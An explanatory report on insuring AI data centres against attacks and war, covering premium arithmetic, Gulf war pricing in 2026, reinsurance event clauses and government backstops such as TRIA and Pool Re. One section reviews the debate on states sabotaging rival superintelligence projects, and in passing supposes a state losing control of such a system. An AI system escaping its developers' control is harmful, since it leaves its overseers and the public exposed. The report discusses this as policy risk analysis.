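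Insurers worry most about hidden information when it affects who buys cover. Adverse selection occurs when customers who know they face a high risk buy more insurance, and the insurer can't tell them from the rest. Suppose 100 owners each want $500 million of cover, and any successful attack would cause a loss of that size. Ninety face a 0.1% annual chance of a successful attack. The other ten host secret military work and face a 2% chance. If all 100 buy, the expected annual loss averages $1.45 million per owner, so the insurer needs to charge each of them at least that much a year.

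The expected loss for the 90 safer owners is only $500,000, so some may decide that cover at $1.45 million is too expensive. If half of them leave, the average expected loss for the remaining owners rises to about $2.2 million. If all 90 leave, it rises to $10 million, and an insurer still charging $1.45 million would lose heavily.

English law gives insurers some protection. A business buying insurance must disclose the important facts it knows or ought to know about the risk, and if it deliberately hides them, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start. A data centre owner with secret government contracts could therefore have to choose between breaking its confidentiality obligations and buying cover that might not pay out.

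There is little evidence so far that adverse selection is a serious problem for data centres. Many owners buy cover because their lenders require it, whatever they know about the risk. Amazon, which presumably knew more than any insurer about the customers at its Gulf sites, reportedly had no insurance for its losses there.

### Would states sabotage a rival's AI?

Some AI researchers and policy writers expect states to attack frontier AI data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This motive would not apply to an ordinary cloud site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which alone possessed superintelligence could overpower its rivals. The rivals could not trust promises that it would use the AI peacefully, and would also be in danger if it lost control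 of the system, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state has less reason to seek dominance through AI if it expects its rivals to disable the attempt. Sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

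Critics doubt that states could see enough of one another's progress for this to work. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to detect. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Each side might also strike early for fear that the other was about to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only while AI projects remain highly visible and easy to disrupt.

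*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. In the war games it describes, China and the United States often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them. It favours earlier limits that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers became good at resisting covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the threat of attack would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

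Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that inspections and agreed steps of escalation would make mistakes less likely. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond, and point out that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States, for instance, has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

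The critics have the stronger case on MAIM's stability, because the inspections that would prevent mistakes do not yet exist. But an insurer needs to know whether a government might act on MAIM's reasoning, even if MAIM is unstable or a bad idea, and the two sides disagree less about that. MIRI accepts that states can't be expected to stand by while a rival develops AI without limits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that lasting dominance would be technically demanding to achieve, but that fear of it could still tempt adversaries into preventive conflict.

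No known attack on a data centre has had this motive. Iran's stated reason was the American military's use of existing technology, and Ukraine's was retaliation. The strikes on the sites that house Yandex's supercomputers show that buildings used for AI training can be hit in a war, but not that anyone would start a war to destroy them.

### Insuring against a rival's beliefs

If the theory is right, the chance of an attack on a frontier campus would depend on how close its developer was to a breakthrough, and on how close a rival government believed it to be. The developer would know its own progress but might not tell its insurer, and it probably would not know what the rival government believed. A developer that had made no breakthrough could still be attacked because of a mistaken intelligence report or its own boasts to investors.

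Insurers could watch visible signs of AI progress, such as chip purchases, new power connections and public claims about automated research. Arnold considers some of these poor measures of real progress. They may be more useful for predicting what a rival believes, since the rival will be watching them too, though it will also have information from spies.

The risk could also rise at several sites at once. Suppose an insurer covers five campuses, each with a 0.5% annual chance of a successful attack that causes an average loss of $525 million. Its expected loss is about $13 million a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least two campuses are hit in the same year is about one in 4,000. If the only risk is that a rival decides to disable all five, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of multiple losses in one year rises to one in 200, and those losses would total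 about $2.6 billion.

Better computer security might not reduce the property insurer's share of the risk. If *Against racing to AGI* is right, a rival that could no longer slow an AI project covertly might consider missiles instead, so fewer digital attacks could mean more physical damage. Spare computing capacity at other sites would help more, because it would shorten any interruption and give the attacker less to gain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this kind of resilience to deter conflict over AI.

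Hendrycks and Khoja add that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or copying their rivals' work. An insurer that watched only the competition between China and the United States could therefore overlook a likely attacker. Many political violence policies would end war cover if an attack led to war between major powers, leaving the owner uninsured against further strikes.

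## How premiums are set and divided into tiers

Once an insurer has estimated the damage from an attack and the chance of one, it can work out a premium. The premium has to cover the expected loss, but also the insurer's capital and running costs, and at a site in a peaceful country these can cost far more than the attacks. A standard formula combines them:

Premium = (expected loss + capital charge) ÷ (1 − expense share)

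The expected loss is the annual chance of a successful attack multiplied by the average payout. The capital charge is the return investors want for leaving money at risk in case of a large claim. The expense share is the part of the premium that covers brokers' commission, salaries and other running costs.

### Pricing the $500 million layer

The layer on the imaginary $20 billion campus pays $275 million on average for property damage after a successful attack. At a 0.2% annual chance of such an attack, the expected loss is $550,000 a year. If the capital charge is $2 million, the insurers need $2.55 million to cover losses and capital. If expenses take 20% of the premium, that $2.55 million is the remaining 80%, so the premium is $2.55 million divided by 0.8, or about $3.2 million.

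| Annual chance of a successful attack | Expected loss | Capital charge | Premium | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.55 million | $2 million | $3.2 million | 0.64% |
| 2% | $5.5 million | $2 million | $9.4 million | 1.9% |
| 2%, capital charge doubled | $5.5 million | $4 million | $11.9 million | 2.4% |
| 0.2%, capital held for the whole layer | $0.55 million | $25 million | $31.9 million | 6.4% |

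When the annual chance of an attack rises tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%, the premium only triples. This is because the expected loss made up only 17% of the original premium, and the insurers need money available for a $500 million claim at either level of risk. With the capital charge fixed at $2 million, the annual chance would have to reach about 8.5%, 43 times the original figure, for the premium to rise tenfold.

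In practice the capital charge would probably rise too. One common actuarial rule sets it in proportion to the standard deviation of the payout, a measure of how widely payouts vary around their average. For rare events the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the chance, so a tenfold increase in the chance raises it about threefold. Under that rule the capital charge would rise from $2 million to $6.3 million and the premium to $14.7 million, less than five times the original price.

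The increase in the last row of the table has a different cause. A large insurer uses the same capital to support many unrelated risks, such as hurricanes in Florida and fires in Japan, because they are unlikely to produce claims together. If the insurers on this layer need only $40 million of capital for it, and investors want 5% a year for the risk, the charge is $2 million. If they have to hold the full $500 million, because they expect an attacker to hit several of their sites at once, the charge is $25 million. This accumulation of risk can raise a premium as much as a greater danger of attack can. Here it makes the premium ten times as high, although the campus is no more likely to be a target.

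### Charging for doubt

The insurers may not trust the 0.2%. The three imaginary experts' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 3% and averaged 1.2%, which would give a premium of about $6.6 million under the formula. The expected loss at a single site is the same as if all three had agreed on 1.2%. But if the most worried expert is right, an insurer using the average has underestimated the risk at every site it covers.

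If an insurer sells this layer to 20 campuses at $6.6 million each, it has about $106 million a year after expenses to pay claims and reward its investors. But if the true chance is 3%, claims will average $165 million a year. Selling to more campuses would increase the shortfall, so the insurer has good reason to add a further margin, called an uncertainty or ambiguity loading.

Competition gives it another reason. If ten insurers quote separately and the owner takes the cheapest quote, the winner will often be the insurer that most underestimated the danger, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

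Surveys of insurance professionals support the idea that they charge more when they are unsure of the risk. Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues (1995), in *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes*, asked American underwriters to price hypothetical earthquake cover. When both the probability and the size of the loss were uncertain, the underwriters wanted roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as when both were known. The same loading would raise the example's $3.2 million premium to between $4.5 million and $5.7 million.

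The reason a probability is uncertain also seems to affect the premium. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous et al., 2011) compared what insurers charged when experts agreed on a range of probabilities with what they charged when experts contradicted each other. Insurers charged more in both cases than for a known probability. For floods and hurricanes they charged most when the experts disagreed, but for fire they charged most when the experts agreed on a range.

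Both studies used hypothetical questions about accidents and natural hazards, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on data centres. I expect the loading for attacks to be larger, because experts who disagree about earthquake risk can still consult a record of past earthquakes, and there is no comparable record of attacks on data centres.

Insurers in the Gulf faced several uncertainties in March 2026. Dyson (2026), reporting for S&P Global, quoted analysts who expected Iranian units to choose more of their own targets as American and Israeli strikes disrupted the chain of command. One of them also thought Gulf states might under-report damage to protect their reputation for safety. Insurance executives were reluctant even to estimate their losses. A premium quoted there that month would combine the danger, the insurer's uncertainty about it and the cost of capital in one number,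 so nobody outside the insurer can tell how much was added for uncertainty.

### Tiers by territory

Insurers seldom know enough to price every site separately, so they sort sites into tiers and charge similar rates within each. Suppose a tier contains ten campuses, nine with a 0.1% annual chance of a successful attack and one with a 1.1% chance. The average is 0.2%, so each owner pays $3.2 million for the example's layer. Separate prices would be about $2.8 million for each of the safer nine and $6.3 million for the riskier one. The safer owners overpay by a little over a tenth, which many would accept to avoid a long argument about intelligence reports. In a war zone, where danger varies much more between sites, a tier this crude would drive the safer owners away.

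Insurers most often set premium tiers by location. For years, Pool Re charged its member insurers by zone, with the highest rates in central London and lower rates in more remote parts of Britain. In April 2025 it began reinsuring each member's terrorism business as a whole, which gave members more freedom over their prices. The old zones still illustrate pricing by location, but a data centre's premium may no longer follow them.

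Australia's terrorism pool divides the country into three tiers. From 2016 it charged insurers 16% of the ordinary property premium in the central business districts of the largest cities, 5.3% in other large urban areas, and 2.6% in the rest of the country. For a site with an ordinary premium of $10 million, the charge would be $1.6 million in central Sydney and $260,000 in the lowest tier. If better fire protection reduced the ordinary premium, it would also reduce the terrorism charge, although it might do nothing to deter an attacker.

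Both pools designed these tiers for commercial property in general, and a city-centre tier mostly reflects the danger to crowded streets and expensive offices. Many data centres are in suburbs or on industrial land. In its threat assessment, Pool Re expects people who attack a data centre to care more about damaging the site than about harming people, so an AI campus in the cheapest zone may be a more likely target than an office block in the most expensive one.

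The London market's Joint War Committee publishes a list of waters that are dangerous for ships. Kennedys' *War with Iran implications for the insurance market* explains that much of the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf was already outside standard hull cover before the 2026 war, so shipowners had to negotiate terms for each call there. Howden Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Howden, reports in *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that the committee expanded the list in early March. The list shows a data-centre insurer where the market sees danger, but it does not set rates for buildings.

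Howden Re also scored seven Middle Eastern countries from 1 to 10 for political violence, and published scores for 12, 15 and 23 March. These scores reflect the risk to a data centre more closely because they concern property on land. But like the threat scores out of 25, they can only be used to rank places.

### Tiers by tenant, type of site and security

In the Gulf, insurers treat Western-operated businesses as more likely targets because they are seen as associated with American and Israeli interests. Howden Re reports that almost all requests for political violence cover in March came from these businesses. Ship insurers made a similar distinction, charging up to 3% of a ship's value for passage through the Strait of Hormuz if the ship had links to the United States, Britain or Israel.

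A data centre's tenant can matter more to its premium than its owner. Quantum Switch Tamasuk owns two data centres in Dammam, in eastern Saudi Arabia, whose customer is Google's parent company, Alphabet. Political violence insurance there now costs several percent of the total insured value, up from less than 1% before the war, according to a December report in the Greek business newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. This is direct evidence of what a data centre with a prominent American tenant pays, but it doesn't show how much of the increase is due to Google, because no price is available for a similar neighbouring site with a Saudi tenant.

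Iran has also widened its threats to include landlords. In late March the Revolutionary Guards listed 18 companies as potential targets, including G42, an AI company from the UAE, and American technology firms. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to provide land, energy or finance to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). An insurer that took these threats seriously would ask about a site's tenants and suppliers before assigning it to a tier.

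Howden Re also divided the threat in the Gulf by type of property, as of 15 March. Energy infrastructure accounted for 38%, ports and terminals 22%, data centres 15%, and hotels and malls 12%, with airports and other civilian property making up the rest. These shares alone do not show that a data centre faces less danger than a refinery, because an insurer would first have to divide each share by the number of sites of that type. A region has many more data centres than refineries.

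Security is the least documented basis for a tier. An insurer could charge less for a site with better guards, fences and separation between buildings, but the public quotes for data centres do not break prices down this way. *Data Centre Market Update* (2026), from the broker Lockton, reports that the highly engineered design of modern facilities has encouraged competitive rates. This is evidence of lower prices for engineering that reduces risks such as fire and equipment failure, not of a discount for security against attackers.

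### The Gulf in 2026

Prices in the Gulf rose within days of the first strikes. Howden Re counted more than 500 new requests for political violence cover and put the typical increase at four to six times the previous price. The table compares the more recent figure from Dammam with those in two accounts from around the end of March, *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* (a *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times) and *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026).

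| Source of the figure | Property | Before the war | During the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howden Re, first week of March | Gulf businesses | Under 1% | About 5% |
| Howden Re, late March | Energy assets | Not given | Up to 10% rate on line |
| S&P analyst in Hindustan Times | Gulf real estate | Well under 1% | 6–8% |
| Aon executive in Hoffman | A $100 million policy | 0.25% | 5% |
| Oikonomikos Tachydromos, December | Dammam data centres | Under 1% | Several percent |

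The 10% quote applies only to energy assets. *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes* (Bolivar, 2026) omits this limitation, so a reader could easily mistake 10% for the going rate for a data centre.

Howden Re's fivefold increase and Aon's twentyfold increase both lead to a wartime rate of about 5% of the cover. The multiples differ because Aon started from 0.25% and Howden Re from an unspecified figure below 1%. The wartime rate is therefore a better guide than the multiple.

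Quoted premium percentages also differ in whether they are based on the cover bought or the property's full value. In Howden Re's example, a $20 million energy project buys $10 million of cover for about $500,000, which is 5% of the cover but 2.5% of the project's value. At the imaginary $20 billion campus, 6% of a $500 million layer would be $30 million a year, while 6% of the full value would be $1.2 billion. The S&P analyst's 6–8% is a share of the property's value, so it can't be compared directly with a rate on line unless the owner insured the property in full.

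Insurers charging 5% could have held very different views of how likely an attack was, depending on their capital charge. On the example's layer, that price would bring in $25 million, or $20 million after expenses. This would match an annual chance of attack of about 6.5% if the capital charge were $2 million, but about 2.2% if it were $14 million. Insurers had good reason to want more for their capital. By late May, political violence insurers faced an estimated $2–3 billion in claims from the war, against worldwide premiums of $1.5–2 billion a year, according to the updated edition of Howden Re's *Strait of Hormuz*.

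Insurers also cut the amount they would cover. Before the war a developer could buy up to $3 billion of war and terrorism cover for one data centre, but by early April Aon thought it could arrange about $100 million at most. In December a broker at WTW gave the example of a project that could have bought $250 million of war cover a year earlier and now struggled to find more than $50 million.

A smaller limit raises the rate on line even if the danger stays the same. In the campus example, every successful attack causes at least $250 million of damage, so a policy for the first $100 million would pay out in full every time. The $500 million layer pays only 55% of its limit on average. At a 2% chance of attack, the expected loss is 2% of the limit on the small policy and 1.1% on the large one. Gulf rates may therefore have risen partly because owners were left with only the bottom of their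 old programmes.

Later figures show no return to pre-war prices. Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that political violence cover has become up to 20 times as expensive in recent months, and mentions both the war with Iran and the Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia that resumed in the summer. EnterpriseAM nevertheless found in October that work on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects had generally continued. Even at a rate of 5%, the layer in the example would cost $25 million a year. That is small beside a $20 billion campus, but the layer would leave most of the campus without war cover.

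### A softer market elsewhere

Early 2026 was a good time to buy ordinary property insurance for a data centre far from the fighting. Lockton described favourable conditions for buyers in the first quarter, with new capacity arriving in Britain, the United States and Asia. Insurers call this a soft market, meaning that they compete for business and prices fall.

Reinsurance prices continued to fall at the 1 April renewals despite the Iran war, and Aon reported cuts of up to 20% in some Asia-Pacific markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Reinsurance Rates Continued Softening During April Renewals, Despite Iran War* (2026). These are prices for general reinsurance, so they show only that insurers elsewhere had little reason to pass on higher costs. In *1 April renewals reflect continued softening, insulated from Middle East volatility* (2026), Howden Re expected upward pressure on political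 violence prices by the middle of the year. In June, a WTW broker said in Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record* that insurers were still offering cover, but were taking smaller shares, tightening terms and charging higher rates.

By the autumn, even ordinary cover was harder to find for the largest sites. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) listed sceptical insurers among developers' newest problems. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus (a very large site built by one of the biggest cloud companies) may be uninsured. That fits the limit of about $8.5 billion on cover for a single large project, which would insure less than half of a $20 billion campus. Rates per dollar of cover can be low even when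 cover is scarce, because insurers may compete hard for a modest share of a campus and still refuse a large share.

The war also seemed to be affecting demand in peaceful countries. Lockton's head of war and terrorism told Hindustan Times that big multinationals outside the Gulf were asking for more terrorism insurance because they feared attacks by extremist cells in the West. He did not say that this had raised the price for data centres.

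### Seven days' notice

Ship insurers can change their terms within days. Many annual war policies allow the insurer to cancel on seven days' notice. *Marine hull insurance rates in the Gulf could rise 50%* (Jain, 2026) reported on 2 March, two days after the war began, that some underwriters had already used this clause. Some liability insurers gave only 72 hours' notice. The insurers then offered new cover at higher rates, one voyage at a time, and by late March nobody was writing annual war policies for ships in the Gulf.

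War-risk premiums for ships have followed the news ever since. *Hormuz war-risk rates surge again as ceasefire collapses* (Garlick, 2026) reported that they reached about 5% of a vessel's value in March, eased during ceasefire talks and surged again in July when a ceasefire collapsed. In November they were again as high as 5%, and sometimes higher, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Insurance costs rise as Qatar's LNG exports recover*. That rate covers a ship for one voyage into the Gulf, whereas the same rate on a data centre normally covers a year.

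Insurers of buildings were much less able to react. Joe Peiser of Aon estimated that about $50 billion of war policies were active in the Middle East at premiums fixed before the fighting. He also pointed out that a data centre, unlike a tanker, cannot be moved away from danger.

A fixed price can be very valuable to the owner. Suppose the owner of the imaginary campus bought the $500 million layer on 1 January for $3.2 million, and a war on 1 March raised the annual chance of a successful attack from 0.2% to 2%. The insurers' expected loss for the year would then be about $4.7 million, more than the whole premium. With a seven-day clause, they could have cancelled in early March, returned the unused premium and quoted a new price.

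Such a clause would still protect the owner against a surprise attack. If an insurer had given seven days' notice on 28 February, the day the war began, its cover would have lasted until 7 March and included the first strikes on Amazon's sites. It would have expired long before the missile attack on Bahrain in July. In Russia, an insurer that gave notice after the strike on Sasovo would still have covered the two more sites that Yandex lost within three days.

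Aviation insurers can usually reprice after a war breaks out, but in 2026 they mostly negotiated higher premiums and issued few formal exclusion notices, according to *How aviation war risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers left the group covering Emirates after the airline resisted a much higher premium, and the lead underwriter then accepted a smaller increase. A data-centre owner could try a similar compromise by agreeing in advance how much the premium would rise if a war began, giving up some of the benefit of a fixed price in return for cover that continued.

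### Buying after the fighting starts

Many Gulf businesses had dropped war cover in the years before 2026 to save money, trusting the region's reputation for safety. The Fairmont the Palm hotel in Dubai, which caught fire early in the war, had insurance against terrorism and sabotage but had not paid extra for war cover. After the first strikes, such businesses tried to buy war cover at the same time. WTW's head of terrorism and political violence told Hindustan Times that most insurers had received well over 300 new applications within a few weeks.

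Late buyers are expensive to insure because the chance of an attack is higher, adverse selection is probably stronger, and a single campaign could bring claims from many of them. Policies already sold at peacetime prices also use up much of the loss insurers can afford in the region, and insurers cannot cancel those policies to make room for late buyers.

An insurer that can afford to lose only $50 million more in the Gulf cannot safely sell a $500 million policy at any premium. Given the limits brokers described, the owner of the imaginary campus could have replaced only a fifth of its $500 million layer in April, and perhaps a tenth in December.

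## How reinsurers and governments share the losses

The owner of the imaginary $20 billion campus could probably insure no more than $8.5 billion of it against fire and other ordinary risks, the usual limit according to Hindustan Times. War and terrorism cover is much scarcer. Before the Iran war, $3 billion was available for one data centre, equal to 15% of the campus's value. By April 2026, Aon could offer $100 million in the Gulf, equal to 0.5%.

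Capacity is the total that insurers will risk, and most of them rely on reinsurers. Suppose an insurer can afford to lose $20 million at one site. If reinsurers take 80% of every loss, it can sell $100 million of cover. If they stop covering the region, it can sell only $20 million, even if it thinks the danger hasn't changed. The combined cover from a hundred such insurers would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion.

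Something similar happened in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices. Reinsurers paid about two thirds of that and then began to exclude terrorism, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The office, part of the US Treasury, put terrorism reinsurance capacity at $4–6 billion in 2005 and $6–8 billion in 2014. For 2023, insurers reported $76.6 billion of reinsurance for a single terrorism loss. But that figure combines contracts held by insurers across the country, so a single campus could draw on only a small part of it.

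### Many campuses, one war

In a hypothetical example, insurers in Dubai, Riyadh and Manama each cover one data centre campus for $500 million. Each keeps $50 million of the risk and passes $450 million to reinsurers in London. A reinsurer that takes 20% of all three contracts could lose $270 million in one war. If its directors have limited its losses from any one conflict to $300 million, it can take only $30 million of the risk on a fourth campus, compared with $90 million on each of the others, even if the fourth is the safest.

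Bolivar reports that in much of the Gulf market, local companies write the political violence policies and pass much of the risk to London, so the same reinsurers cover many apparently separate insurers. American data centres also cluster, in places such as Virginia and Texas. But the known non-state attackers have rarely been able to hit several large sites at once, so this clustering is a bigger worry with tornadoes or war than with arson.

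### When weeks of strikes become one event

Reinsurance contracts usually pay per event, so after a long campaign of attacks the insurer and reinsurer have to agree how many events there were. Many contracts use an hours clause, which counts all losses within a set period, often 72 hours for riots and political violence, as one event. Some also require the losses to fall within one city or country.

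The three Yandex sites hit in October 2026 show how much can depend on whether strikes count as one event. Suppose one insurer had covered all three and lost $100 million at each. Its reinsurer pays up to $150 million per event, after the insurer has borne the first $50 million. A 72-hour period that began with the strike on Sasovo on 8 October would end at the same hour on 11 October, the day of the strike on Vladimir. Whether Vladimir was part of the same event would depend on the exact times of the two strikes.

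| Number of events | Loss in each event | Reinsurer pays | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Two | $200 million and $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Three | $100 million each | $150 million | $150 million |

The insurer would want the losses counted as two events, and it could probably arrange this because many clauses let the insurer choose when a period starts. But if each site had cost only $40 million, the insurer would want a single event, because the reinsurer would pay $70 million for the combined loss but nothing for three separate losses below the $50 million threshold. Contracts also commonly limit how many times the reinsurer must pay the full amount in a year, which matters a lot in a war that lasts for months.

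Where a contract has no hours clause, English tribunals consider how closely the losses are linked in time, place, cause and intention. After hijackers blew up three airliners together at a Jordanian airstrip in 1970, an arbitrator found one event. Arbitrators later decided that the two aircraft strikes on the World Trade Center, minutes apart, were two events, and the High Court upheld their decision in 2013.

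The Gulf strikes are harder to classify than either case, because they came from one government in one war but hit several countries over several months. The reinsurance broker Howden Re thinks attacks on energy sites in different Gulf countries could count as one event, which would use up the reinsurers' limits faster and leave insurers with more of the loss. An insurer covering data centres in both Bahrain and the UAE has the same problem, and would benefit from agreeing on the definition of an event before buying reinsurance.

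### Why insurers left war on land to governments

Insurers used to cover war on land. During the First World War, underwriters at Lloyd's sold cover against Zeppelin raids, and the British government began selling it too in 1915. The bombing of Spanish cities in the late 1930s persuaded insurers that a single air campaign could ruin them, and by 1938 the London market had agreed to exclude war on land from its policies. It continued to insure ships against war, which are scattered across the oceans and can change course.

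Governments in the Second World War filled the gap in different ways. Britain's War Damage Act of 1941 set up a compulsory scheme that covered damage from the first day of the war. Most building owners paid a tenth of their property's annual rental value each year for five years, and the state paid any claims the contributions did not cover. Because the rate was the same beside the London docks as in a Welsh village, a voluntary scheme would have attracted mostly owners in areas likely to be bombed.

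The United States created what became the War Damage Corporation in December 1941, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. From July 1942 the corporation sold voluntary policies through private insurers, which did the paperwork and took a tenth of the profits and losses. Hardly any bombs reached the American mainland, so the corporation collected far more than it paid out. In both countries the government put up nearly all the money at risk and relied on the insurers' offices and staff. A modern government could divide the work this way for data centres, because private insurers already know how to assess the damage.

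### The American backstop

In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which created a federal backstop that pays part of the losses above what private insurers bear. The law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most types of commercial property and liability policy, but it does not set the price, and owners can decline the cover.

The Treasury pays nothing until the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attack must be violent or dangerous and must normally cause damage in the United States and more than $5 million of property and casualty losses. The attackers must also have been trying to coerce American civilians or to influence the government by coercion. No Treasury Secretary has certified an attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

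That last condition could exclude some attacks on AI campuses. Arson by an anarchist who wants to change government policy would probably meet it, but an attack meant only to damage one AI company might not. A foreign government that covertly sabotaged a campus to delay a rival's AI, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts, might not want to coerce anyone, and would prefer the Americans to blame an accident.

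The law's own war exclusion is narrow. For property, it bars certification only if the attack was part of a war declared by Congress, which last declared one in 1942. The Secretary could therefore certify a foreign drone strike on a campus in Virginia, but this would rarely help the owner, because the Treasury reimburses only losses that the insurer covers. An insurer that excludes war from its ordinary policy does not have to include war in the terrorism cover it offers.

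### A $1.5 billion loss

Once the Secretary has certified an attack, four numbers determine what the Treasury pays:

- The whole industry's insured losses from certified attacks in the year must exceed $200 million, the programme's trigger.
- Each insurer bears a deductible of 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the types of insurance that the programme covers.
- Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80% and the insurer pays 20%.
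- Neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for the part of the year's total losses above $100 billion.

The table applies these rules to two insurers with the same loss. One is a large commercial insurer with $5 billion of relevant premium. The other has $50 million and is a captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself.

| | Large insurer | Captive |
|---|---|---|
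| Relevant premium | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Insured loss | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Deductible | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Insurer's 20% of the rest | $100 million | $298 million |
| Insurer's total | $1.1 billion | $308 million |
| Treasury pays | $400 million | $1.192 billion |

The Treasury pays the captive about three times as much, only because the captive collects less premium. A technology company rich enough to own an insurer could therefore get more federal help than a competitor that bought cover on the open market.

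Insurers of the $500 million layer on the imaginary campus would often get no federal money. If ten insurers shared the layer equally, each could lose $50 million. Any of them with more than $250 million of relevant premium would have a deductible above $50 million, so it would get no federal money unless other losses from attacks that year took it past the deductible. The backstop mostly protects large insurers from a disaster that hits many of their policies at once. It also would not cover the $2.5 billion that a severe attack would leave with the owner, because that part is uninsured.

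After paying insurers, the Treasury must recover the money through a surcharge on commercial policies. For an attack of this size it must collect 140% of what it spent, so a $400 million payment would lead to $560 million in surcharges. Shops, factories and churches would pay the surcharge even if they had declined terrorism cover. Recovery becomes partly optional only if the insurance industry's own payments exceed $58.7 billion, the threshold for 2026, which would take a much larger attack.

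### An attack on Ashburn

In 2026, the Federal Insurance Office asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, part physical and part digital, on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The totals below combine the estimates from the three categories of insurer.

| Type of loss | Insured loss | Treasury pays |
|---|---|---|
| Property and injured workers | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
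| Cyber | $12.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| All losses, as insurers reported them | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

Nearly nine tenths of the loss comes from cyber policies, mostly because so many businesses depend on the cloud services in those buildings. A frontier training campus with few outside customers would probably have a very different mix, with more property damage and much less cyber loss. The answers show the same effect as the invented captive in the earlier example, in that the Treasury would pay 48% of the captives' losses and only 26% of the larger domestic insurers'. It would later have to collect about $6.8 billion in surcharges.

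The Treasury might not certify the digital part of such an attack. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, summarises a 2025 study by Congress's audit office, which doubted that many cyberattacks would meet the law's requirements on violence, coercion and the location of the damage. If the Treasury certified only the physical damage, private insurers might have to cover most of the $12.9 billion, unless their policies excluded it.

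### Will Congress extend it?

The programme expires at the end of 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it to the end of 2034, according to APPA, which represents publicly owned American electricity companies. The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills add seven years but differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it.

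Supporters in the Senate had also proposed adding the extension to the annual defence bill. The House passed its defence bill, but on 14 July a Senate vote to start debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called the defence bill's future uncertain. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and supporters would then have to start again with a year left before the programme expires.

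A delay in extending the programme would affect campuses well before 2028. Insurers are already negotiating policies that run past the end of 2027. When earlier extensions came late, some policies contained clauses that cancelled terrorism cover if the programme expired. A lender financing a campus that takes three years to build would be reluctant to accept such a clause.

The House bill in the Congressional Record (2026) would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029, which makes no difference to a site worth billions. Its new deadlines matter more. The Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide whether to certify the attack within 90 days of the announcement. If it lacked information, it could extend the review until a year after the damage. Once the deadline had passed, the Treasury could no longer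 certify the attack.

Insurers would welcome an earlier answer, but investigators may need longer than a year. Nobody has established who attacked the San Jose substation in 2013, and German prosecutors took almost four years to indict a suspect for the Nord Stream explosions. After a similar attack on a data centre, the Treasury might have to decide before anybody knew the motive.

### Pool Re and cover in wartime

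Pool Re, a British reinsurer owned by its member insurers, was set up in 1993 after IRA bombs in the City of London. Its members bear the first part of a terrorism loss, and Pool Re pays the rest from the premiums it has saved. It also buys £2.85 billion of reinsurance of its own. If both ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed, and Pool Re would repay the loan from future premiums.

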